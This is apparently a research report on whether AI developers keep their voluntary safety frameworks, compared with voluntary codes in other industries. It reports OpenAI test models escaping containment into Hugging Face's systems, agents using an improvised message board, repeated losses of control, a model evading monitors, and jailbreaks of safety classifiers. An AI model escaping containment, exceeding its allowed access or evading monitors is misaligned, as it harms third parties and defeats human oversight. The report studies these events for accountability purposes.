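In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, looking for answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit that California filed in November (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

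OpenAI had received warnings, according to its own account, summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In late May, an internal team noticed that models in testing were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response.

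The February dispute then returned in a stronger form. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that this combination seemed to call for the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's narrower reading, and asked where they were.

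OpenAI explained in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, chiefly internal use of its most advanced models and its largest training runs. It had not monitored every test or training run in which a model could use tools. It later said that the safeguards already on its public products would probably have prevented the attack, but those safeguards were not in place where the models escaped.

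Some of that was deliberate and consistent with the framework, which calls for testing versions of OpenAI's models that rarely refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, the tests would underestimate what the models can do. A model that rarely refuses needs stronger containment, and OpenAI's failed. The company could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", or that it didn't know about the models' autonomy until they had demonstrated it. The attack is therefore strong evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, but somewhat weaker evidence that OpenAI broke a particular clause.

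Critics also argued that the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this but that OpenAI might be able to dispute it. One definition of Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the attack may not have been serious enough. The alternative definition has no such requirement and covers a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Whether the July attack qualifies depends on how novel it was and how well defended Hugging Face was.

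OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. On 7 August it listed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and on 1 September it called Astra the first model it had rated Critical. Astra was not involved in the attack, so OpenAI evidently did not rate the unreleased model Critical either.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its monitoring and test environments. The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A court has yet to decide the allegations. But the attorney general can demand internal records, so this case has a better chance of establishing the facts than any earlier dispute about a framework.

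### Safeguards that customers noticed

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its policy required them for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so the policy required the company to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold.

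Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a second person's approval for certain kinds of access and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. For users, the most important change was the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. In tests Anthropic had already published, an earlier version of the classifiers, run on an older Claude model, cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also raised the cost of running the model by about 24 percent and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

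Those figures suggest that most customers would barely have noticed the classifiers, while Anthropic paid a substantial computing bill. But Anthropic produced the figures itself, and the system it used for Opus 4 may have performed differently. Biology researchers doing legitimate work would also have met more refusals than the average customer. The company limited the burden by keeping Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model released the same day, under the older safeguards.

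The activation counts as compliance with the policy in force that day. But Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the old one. The rule on user-facing safeguards didn't change in the same way, so the evidence of compliance is stronger for the classifiers than for the security controls.

OpenAI has treated several models as High for biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it said it planned stronger safeguards and more outside testing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer and was the first product it treated as High. It has given later models the same rating, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex, even though it built both for writing software.

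OpenAI could have used a weak test result to argue for a lower rating and fewer restrictions, but it did not. Every model it tested alongside GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert's 42 percent on open-ended questions about fixing laboratory procedures, though they all beat the median expert's 22.1 percent on questions about virology experiments. The threshold is about helping novices, so a model could reach it without matching experts.

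OpenAI's biological safeguards include a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier detects when a conversation touches on a sensitive subject, and a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer is safe to show. The company later built a similar monitor for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that in a deliberately difficult test, only about 24 percent of the answers the cyber monitor flagged were harmful or high-risk. It accepted that the monitor would sometimes block legitimate work. It also required people who often used the riskier cyber functions to prove their identity.

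OpenAI kept its promise to apply safeguards, but outsiders can't say whether they were strong enough to meet a standard. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the cyber monitor and found six jailbreaks that worked on every sample task. The UK's AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these results should not block the release, because such methods would be hard for attackers to discover and its other checks would catch many of them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, had warned that it was very unclear how much assurance the misuse safeguards had to provide.

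Models at this level might not have been eligible for release under OpenAI's original rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. That limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the difference between the versions of the framework is smaller than it sounds.

### Slowing down in August 2026

OpenAI says it paused training because of both the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be "Critical". Some reports say it paused because it had rated Astra Critical, but the formal rating came later.

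Immediately after the attack, OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI said a significant number of these jobs were still on hold and the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

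The burden also fell partly on customers. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it warned that the new checks could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If a monitor stopped a task in ChatGPT, the user might have to review it before continuing, while a task run through the API would end.

The pause was real and expensive, but smaller training runs continued, so it complied with the framework's halt clause only on the lenient reading. The pause also doesn't settle whether the safeguards were good enough for Astra's release. OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

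A pause does not by itself show that a company is following its framework. In mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). By 2 September it had disclosed a temporary pause in some advanced training, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). More than six months earlier, it had dropped its general commitment to pause.

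### Which duties companies keep, and which cases come to light

In these cases, companies did better on safeguards for their products than on those for their own research. OpenAI admitted in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its cybersecurity work had so far focused mainly on misuse by customers. Misuse protections are part of the product, so government testers and hostile users can attack them and expose weaknesses. Outsiders cannot test a company's internal monitoring in this way, so a company can neglect it for months without anyone else finding out.

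More of the documented lapses involve commitments to publish than commitments to test or delay, but publishing commitments are also the easiest to check. Anyone can compare dates to see whether a model card is late. Disputes about testing have mostly concerned which model a company tested or what it did with the results, and critics rarely have the evidence to show that a company ran no tests at all. Commitments to delay have rarely applied. OpenAI's halt clause is the only one discussed here that may have taken effect, and one case is too few to show whether companies usually keep such commitments.

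The choice of examples probably makes some of these patterns look stronger than they are. The Midas Project made or publicised most of the allegations, and Johnston and Calvin appear repeatedly in the press coverage. That doesn't make the allegations wrong, but a watchdog looks for violations and has little reason to report that a company tested a model properly and released it on time. Critics also find more to criticise at companies that disclose more. The case against GPT-5.3-Codex relies heavily on admissions in OpenAI's system card, and a company with a vaguer card might have escaped the accusation.

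Companies also choose which examples to publicize, and they have less reason to announce failures. Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI announced its August pause, and most of the figures on what these measures cost come from the companies themselves. According to the California complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 occasions.

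Researchers could reduce both biases by choosing their cases before they know how each one turned out. They could check every major model that the large companies released in a given year against every duty in the company's framework at the time. That would work well for duties to publish and for some duties to test. To check safeguards and delays inside a company, they would also need its internal records.

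## What does the record of voluntary codes in other fields show?

Researchers have systematically checked whether companies in other fields kept promises to buy back their own shares, pollute less or respect human rights. They often found decoupling, in which a company formally adopts a policy but leaves its practice largely unchanged. But some codes did change companies' behavior, usually when somebody outside the company was checking.

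### Share buybacks

Buyback plans give the clearest measure of decoupling because both the promise and the result are numbers. A company announces that its board has approved buying back a certain number of its shares. The share price usually rises because investors take the plan as a sign that managers are confident and won't waste spare cash. But the plan doesn't set exact purchase dates, so the company can benefit from the higher price and then buy few shares or none.

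Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991, when investors were pressing managers to be more accountable. In each year that a share buyback plan was in force, companies bought an average of 9 percent of the shares they could have bought under it. For plans from the previous ten years, companies had left an average of 57 percent of the shares unbought.

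Companies carried out less of their plans when the chief executive had more power over the board, for example because most directors had joined after the chief executive did. They also carried out less when they shared directors with companies that had neglected their own plans, so the practice may have spread between boards.

These effects were small, though. A typical difference in the chief executive's power was associated with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in the yearly figure, from an average of 9%. The result gives a little support to critics who worry that OpenAI's chief executive can overrule its safety advisers.

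A company may announce a buyback honestly and still not complete it, since a price war or a lawsuit might use up the money. Westphal and Zajac measured what companies did, not what they intended. Intent matters legally, because Baker, Veit and Powell note in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that a company breaks the law if it deliberately announces a bigger buyback than it expects to make.

Executive pay provides a related case. Westphal and Zajac's *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998) covered more than 400 companies over ten years, many of which adopted plans to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests. Companies never granted any shares under 54 percent of these plans. Investors still reacted well to the unused plans, and companies that adopted them were less likely to make reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's power. An empty policy can therefore do harm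 by taking the place of real reform.

*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) reports that companies that adopted these pay plans early were more likely to be serious about them, while later adopters may have wanted to appear well managed. AI companies that published frameworks only when the Seoul deadline arrived might fit that pattern, but a dozen documents are too few to test it.

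### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The US chemical industry wrote Responsible Care in 1989, after the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent over a decade. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. The industry's main trade association required all its members to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

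The programme required certain practices but set no limits on how much pollution companies could emit. One requirement was "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had never done so.

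In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they didn't clean up any faster. By one of King and Lenox's estimates, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have reported great progress and credited the programme. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably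 wasn't the reason.

It is less certain that joining made companies improve more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement relative to the rest of the industry was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. If the programme shifted public pressure onto non-members, it could have reduced their pollution, and that reduction would count against the programme in this comparison.

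The industry had changed the programme by the time a student newspaper asked about these findings. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted its reply, which was that it had modernized the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In 2005 Responsible Care introduced outside monitoring of its members. A later study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado found that members then began to pollute less than non-members, according to Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?*

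This is probably the best evidence that outside checks matter, because it compares the same programme in the same industry before and after they began. But the industry had made other changes too, and some of the credit may belong to the researchers rather than the auditors. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme.

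### The UN Global Compact

Companies that join the UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, promise to respect ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a company sends a letter of support from its chief executive. It must then report on its progress every year, but the Compact doesn't verify the reports. Until 2009, a company could go four years without filing one before the Compact removed it. The Compact's director, Georg Kell, said in 2010 that it "does not make judgments" and that he had deliberately kept it easy to join.

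Critics accused members of the UN Global Compact of "bluewashing", or wrapping themselves in the blue UN flag. To test this, Berliner and Prakash studied 2,950 listed US companies, including 42 members, between 2000 and 2010. They used a commercial database that records each company's strengths and concerns. Strengths include a recycling programme or a written human rights policy. Concerns include hazardous waste and major labour controversies in the supply chain, and fixing these usually costs more than adding strengths.

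Berliner and Prakash compared how companies changed after joining with how non-members changed over the same years. Members gained about one more strength than non-members, but also about half a concern more. Berliner and Prakash concluded that members were taking cheap, visible steps and avoiding expensive ones. Earlier research on the environmental ratings supports this conclusion, because concerns correlated with actual pollution and strengths did not. A tally of the elements in a safety framework, such as METR's, is closer to a count of strengths than of concerns.

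There were only 42 members, so a few bad years at a few companies could affect the averages. Members also had more concerns than other companies before they joined, perhaps because companies with a bad reputation had more to gain from the UN's name. Berliner and Prakash therefore matched each member with five companies of similar size and profits. The gap shrank but did not disappear. They also found no sign that members' concerns got extra scrutiny, though a labour scandal can enter a database only if somebody uncovers it. The evidence that membership failed to reduce serious problems is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence that it made them worse.

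### When companies police themselves

Some companies do keep promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

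Companies that volunteer when nobody is threatening them may simply be more sincere, so the finding about threats doesn't necessarily mean that penalties backfire. The finding about past conduct is a reason to doubt that a code will reform the worst companies.

Manufacturers around the world seek certificates showing that they meet management standards set by ISO, an international standards body. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified companies in China still chose how fully to comply, depending partly on how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers.

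### Human rights treaties

Governments also make promises for the sake of reputation. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, compared countries' ratification of human rights treaties with how much their governments repressed people between 1976 and 1999. Ratification alone was not associated with less repression, and was sometimes associated with more. But governments repressed people less in countries whose citizens had more ties to international campaigning and civic organizations.

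Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui took this as a sign that activists can use a treaty's legitimacy to pressure a government, even one that never meant to comply. That is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. Ties to international organizations are a rough measure of activism, and citizens may form them more easily where the government is already less repressive. The study also doesn't follow particular activists as they use a treaty to change a policy.

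### What separated the codes that worked

Outside checking has the best evidence behind it, mainly because of what happened to Responsible Care after 2005, but it doesn't always work. Berliner and Prakash review research on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that relies on outside audits. The standard improved American facilities' compliance with the Clean Air Act, but a British study found no improvement in compliance. An auditor who checks that a company has a procedure may not notice that the procedure achieves little.

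The effect of sanctions is harder to separate from that of inspections, because programmes with real penalties also tend to have independent inspectors. King and Lenox point to the US nuclear industry, whose operators set up a body to oversee safety at their plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the body in detail, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when an operator wouldn't cooperate. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and the commission once ordered a shutdown in response.

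A regulator's sponsorship isn't enough to make a voluntary programme work. Companies that joined one run by the US Environmental Protection Agency cut their toxic emissions more than others did, but the Department of Energy's Climate Wise programme seems to have achieved little. The regulators in Short and Toffel's study had a much more active role, since they were inspecting the facilities.

The evidence on whether organized monitors help is mixed. The treaty study suggests that they do, but large investors had little effect on whether companies carried out their buyback plans. Companies with more of their shares held by pension funds and other institutions completed, if anything, less of their plans. These investors had money at stake and could check what companies did, but Westphal and Zajac suspected that they were too easily satisfied by the formal signs of good management.

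### Where the comparison with AI is weak

King and Lenox could compare about 1,500 companies, but only twelve AI companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, so one company's conduct could change any average. There is also no good comparison group, since most leading developers have frameworks. Those without one, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, differ from OpenAI or Anthropic in size, country and much else.

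The harms also differ in how often they occur. A factory pollutes every day, so a year of emissions data is good evidence of how well its managers control pollution. King and Lenox did not judge companies by their accidents, which are too rare to be informative, even though the Bhopal accident was one of the main reasons for Responsible Care. AI companies' frameworks are mostly about catastrophes that have never happened. A company could ignore its framework for years without causing one, and its record would look the same as that of a company that followed every clause.

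Researchers studying AI companies also have no equivalent of the toxic emissions reports, which cover the same chemicals at every factory. Many of the companies' promises apply only once a model reaches a certain threshold, so a company that never applies a safeguard may have broken its promise or may never have had a model that reached the threshold.

The method Westphal and Zajac used for buybacks would be the easiest to apply to AI companies' commitments, at least those with a due date, such as publishing a report. It would measure decoupling, but not whether the commitments made anyone safer.

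Nuclear power is a closer match to AI than the chemical industry is, because it also involves few companies and rare disasters. But the success of its voluntary code is not very reassuring for AI. Regulation had reduced competition between nuclear operators, so they had less to lose by being careful, whereas AI companies compete fiercely. Regulators could also close a nuclear plant.

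## Can a promise made for reputation still hold a company to account?

Critics can quote a safety framework against the company that published it, even if the company only wanted to look good. If enough people care whether the company keeps its word, it may do so to protect its reputation. But the promise could also satisfy people who would otherwise have pressed for something stronger. Which effect is stronger depends mostly on how likely outsiders are to catch a breach, how much the company would then lose, and how easily it could change the promise beforehand.

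### Why the motive may not matter

The political theorist Jon Elster called one version of this idea "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". *Strategic Uses of Argument* (Elster, 1995) discusses negotiation and debate, including at the American constitutional convention. People who want a rule because it suits them can seldom say so, so they argue that it is fair to everyone. They would then look like opportunists if they dropped the principle as soon as it worked against them. In a passage that opens Martí Mármol's article *Democracia y deliberación*, Elster says he expects people to settle their conflicts more fairly as a result.

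Eriksen (2009) complains that Elster ends up explaining things mainly by self-interest. That is an advantage when the argument is applied to companies' promises, because it works even if nobody at the company is sincere. A bigger difficulty is that a company can post a framework on its website without anyone challenging it, whereas delegates at a convention have opponents in the room who will respond.

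The management scholars Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen made a similar case about corporate social responsibility in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). By aspirational talk they mean a company describing itself in terms that its practices don't yet match. They argued that this gap isn't necessarily bad, because the words can lead to improvements even if the company never fully lives up to them. In *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021) they ignore the speaker's sincerity, which is hard to establish and, they think, irrelevant to whether a statement succeeds.

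One of their examples is Shell, whose lofty statements about sustainable development forced it to talk to its critics and eventually to change some of what it did, according to a study they cite. Lisa Koep, who interviewed people working on corporate responsibility in Britain, Ireland and the United States, also found that public statements prompted action inside companies. One executive called them a "commitment device", according to a summary by Emerald Publishing. Her interviewees may make such statements as part of their jobs, which gives them some reason to view the statements favorably.

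### How a promise can take the place of action

The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson expects the opposite, that talk will make action less likely. A company that sets up a gender equality council, for example, reassures everyone that it is dealing with the issue, and can then delay action or never take it. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020), in *Timely Hypocrisy?*, think Brunsson turns a real risk into too general a rule. But they concede that Hershey, Mars, Nestlé and Toms have all supported ending child slavery while West Africa's cheap cocoa still depends on child labour. The unused executive pay plans that Westphal and Zajac studied also fit Brunsson's theory, since investors liked them and the companies then made fewer real reforms.

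Christensen and his co-authors think aspirational talk works if it meets "optimal pressure from stakeholders". The study of human rights treaties reached a similar conclusion about citizens with ties to international campaigns. But "optimal" makes the theory hard to test, because whether or not a company improves, the result can be explained afterwards by calling the pressure about right, too strong or too weak.

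Pressure can also come from a company's own staff. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, argues that employees at first listen to their managers' stated ideals and check them against practice, but disengage if managers keep repeating the ideals and nothing changes. A safety framework could therefore lose its most knowledgeable critics without anyone outside the company noticing.

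Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if a company has little interest in reducing risk and "just made the commitment to look good", the commitment probably does little or nothing. He thinks the company will probably abandon it once keeping it would clearly hurt the company. He was defending Anthropic's decision to drop one of its own commitments, but he could still be right.

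### A small model of the choice

Suppose that publishing a promise brings a company a benefit B, in sales, recruits or goodwill, and that keeping the promise costs C. If the company breaks it, outsiders catch the breach with probability p, in which case the company loses L. Keeping the promise is then worth B − C, and breaking it is worth B − pL on average. A company that cares only about these sums will keep the promise only if C is no greater than pL.

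Suppose a promise brings a company a reputational benefit of B = 100, keeping it costs C = 60, and being caught breaking it costs L = 150. If outsiders catch one breach in five, the company gets 70 on average from an empty promise and 40 from keeping its word, so it breaks the promise. If they catch half of all breaches, an empty promise is worth only 25, so the company complies. The two choices are worth the same when the chance of being caught, p, is 0.4.

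The reputational benefit of publishing a framework, B, is the same whether or not the company complies, so it affects only the decision to publish. This is Elster's point in another form. A company might publish a framework purely for that benefit and still be better off complying with it, so proof that the company benefits from looking safe doesn't show that its promises are empty.

More scrutiny can backfire, however. Suppose compliance cost 110 instead of 60. The company would lose 10 by publishing a framework and complying with it. If outsiders caught more than two thirds of breaches, it would also lose by publishing and cheating, so it would do best to publish nothing. In practice, it might publish a vaguer framework, which would cost less to follow and make breaches harder to detect.

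### When the company can rewrite the promise

AI companies can also change the text before acting against it. Let R be the downside of doing this for the company, including staff time, bad press and any lost trust. If R is 20, rewriting is better for the company than either of the other choices.

| What the company does | Value | If outsiders catch 1 breach in 5 | If outsiders catch 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
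| Publishes and complies | B − C | 40 | 40 |
| Publishes and breaks the promise | B − pL | 70 | 25 |
| Publishes, then rewrites the promise | B − R | 80 | 80 |

Better detection no longer helps, because rewriting leaves no breach to catch. The company would still get 80 by rewriting even if outsiders caught every breach. It now complies only if C exceeds neither pL nor R.

R depends on who notices. Suppose the company changed the text with half of the benefit still to come, and people then stopped giving it credit. The company would lose another 50, rewriting would be worth only 30, and it would do better to comply. If nobody noticed, it would keep the full benefit and lose almost nothing. Quiet revisions therefore matter more than their often modest content suggests.

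Karnofsky denies that companies can rewrite these policies whenever they like. He calls the work of getting version 3.0 adopted "very long and effortful". He would like future changes to meet some friction, but less than that rewrite did, and he wants people to judge each change on its merits instead of presuming that any loosening is bad. In the model's terms, he wants R to be high for bad changes and low for good ones. That would be ideal if outsiders could tell them apart, but they often can't, and a company has an obvious interest in presenting every change as a good one.

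The cost of complying is also likely to rise. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes an unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who believed in February 2024 that voluntary governance works only for a time, because competitive pressures take over close to human-level AI. That is one anonymous opinion, but Anthropic later gave much the same reason for dropping its pause commitment. If C rose from 60 to 100 in the invented example, outsiders would have to catch two thirds of breaches to make compliance worthwhile, even if the company couldn't rewrite the promise. If keeping the promise meant pausing for years, as Karnofsky feared, hardly any loss of reputation would be large enough to deter a breach.

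Karnofsky's pessimism therefore seems right for promises that are hard to keep but too strong for those that are easy to keep. Even a company with no interest in safety might well publish a report on time if missing the deadline would embarrass it.

The model treats a company as a single person calculating what to do, so it leaves out much of how a promise works inside a company. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it published a report explaining why it thought they met its standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later considered exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers worked, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to the report. Staff were more careful because they expected to have to write down a reason, even though nobody had caught Anthropic doing anything wrong.

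Habryka questioned in a comment whether the jailbreak protections that Karnofsky credits to the RSP count as a success. He thought that about ten hours of effort would get past the safeguards on basically any model, a small obstacle for someone serious about building a biological weapon, but he said he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject. Even if he is right, the promise could still have made the company work harder on the safeguards.

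### The lawmakers' letter to Google

British lawmakers tried to hold Google to its promises in August 2025, after it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at Seoul. PauseAI UK, a campaign group, had asked its volunteers to email their members of parliament about it. The letter's web page lists 63 signatories from more than ten parties, including a former defence secretary and two bishops.

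The letter quotes Google's own promises against it. The commitment to use outside testers applied only "as appropriate", so Google could have kept it without using any. But Google had also agreed to disclose "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders were involved. That commitment is harder to evade, because a company that used no outside testers would have to say so. According to the letter, Google had refused to tell journalists whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

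The signatories asked Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model and give the dates of their work. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK institute and other third parties tested its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). This partly answered the third request, since Google had now named the institute. But the statement Nolan quotes gives no dates, names no other testers and doesn't mention a timetable.

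The letter can't have prompted the safety documents themselves, because Google published a six-page model card in April and a longer report in late June, two months before the letter appeared.

Journalists are more likely to have influenced the model card. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the missing report seemed to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The card appeared a week later. Google may have been about to publish it anyway, so the timing is only suggestive. Critics also did not secure a lasting change, since Google updated Deep Think in February 2026 without showing any new risk tests.

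Anyone could see that the card was missing, so p was close to 1, and six pages can't have taken Google much work to write. Under the model, then, Google was probably late because it expected to lose very little. The letter didn't threaten a penalty, although some of its signatories could vote for one. Google may instead have sincerely thought that a card wasn't due for a model it called experimental. The signatories' first request would have ruled out that defence in future.

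Companies have used definitions to avoid such duties before. Nolan notes that OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so the label was defensible. But critics could not then easily quote a promise about frontier models against the company.

In other cases, critics have received explanations more often than changes. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, led only to a promise of clarification. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could have a larger effect, because a win for the state would give other companies reason to expect a bigger loss from breaking their own policies.

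### Are frameworks worth more as commitments or as disclosures?

Anthropic's narrowing of its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 led to a useful argument about what frameworks are for in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a forum thread that the AI safety researcher started in 2024. Greenblatt had objected to the late change.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Greenblatt, was not sure that Anthropic had done anything wrong, since a company may reasonably lower a standard as it learns more about a risk. Cotton-Barratt admitted that outsiders would struggle to tell this from a biased decision. He thought that voluntary policies give less assurance than people usually think, and that their value lies in showing how a company is weighing the tradeoffs at a given moment.

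Greenblatt put more weight on what people can do with that information. If a company publishes its policy well ahead, outsiders can comment on it and press for a better one, but they may not have time to understand and respond to a last-minute change. Greenblatt accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes have to make one, but wanted people to regard it as somewhat bad by default, especially without a good explanation.

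Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic to this and suggested that companies commit to a public comment period before a change takes effect. Even a short one might help, because it would make a promise harder to rewrite while still letting a company correct a rule that turned out to be wrong.

Greenblatt's criticism did not lead Anthropic to restore the old standard. Nine months later, Karnofsky described confusion within the company about what the standard had meant. Some people thought it required Anthropic to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he believes Anthropic probably met that version. His account makes the change look less like a minor clarification, at least to those who had read the standard strictly, but it came too late for anyone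 to use before the launch.

Promises to disclose should be easier to enforce than promises to pause, since they are less of a burden to keep and outsiders can more easily see when a company breaks them. But Google's late model card shows that these advantages aren't enough if nobody penalizes the company for being late. Disclosure also works only if someone finds the time to read what the company publishes.

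### What did Anthropic's reversal cost the company?

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 is the best available test of R, the penalty for rewriting a promise. No penalty is visible in the company's finances. Its annualised revenue more than quadrupled between the end of 2025 and May 2026, a period that includes the reversal.

That growth doesn't rule out the possibility that the reversal harmed Anthropic, because a company growing that fast could lose some safety-minded customers and investors without any visible effect on its totals. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that week, and its refusal to give way may have won back some of the goodwill it lost. Mowshowitz, a severe critic of the reversal, gave the company credit for that refusal. He now has more hope for a company that takes a stand in the present than for one that promises to do so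 later.

The effect on staff is no clearer. Anthropic's reputation for safety still attracted Jacob Coxon in 2026, though Coxon may have accepted the job before February. A fairer test would compare how many candidates turned down job offers and how many safety researchers left in the months before and after the change. Anthropic could also check whether banks and hospitals, which seem to care most about safety, renewed their contracts less often than other customers after the change.

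More evidence of lost trust comes mostly from people who follow Anthropic closely. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. By April 2026, according to Mowshowitz, the market price implied a chance of about 0 percent. This is a rare numerical measure of how much people believe a promise, although the price was that low mostly because Anthropic had deleted the promise. The delay Anthropic announced in November doesn't contradict the estimate, because it was voluntary.

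Some of the harshest critics had little trust to lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Williams and Freund's view is more informative because they largely accepted Anthropic's reasons. They still thought people might now have less confidence in Anthropic's new commitments, and that the company could rebuild trust only by keeping them.

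Anthropic kept its standing relative to its rivals. Axios reports that it ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, with a C+. Its main rivals had also weakened their pause commitments, so a customer or recruit who wanted a company with a firm commitment had few alternatives. That probably made the reversal less damaging to Anthropic than it would have been in 2023.

Anthropic's candour probably also reduced the damage to its reputation, since even Mowshowitz thanked the company for it. Critics who punish an open reversal as harshly as a secret breach give companies less reason to be open. But if critics forgive a reversal because it was open, any company can escape a promise by announcing that it will no longer keep it.

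Changing its policy may hurt Anthropic most the next time it wants people to believe it. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, described the new policy as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most leverage. Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm if the company is "just playing around with different commitments". If many people agree with him, Anthropic will benefit less from its next promise, even if it fully intends to keep it.

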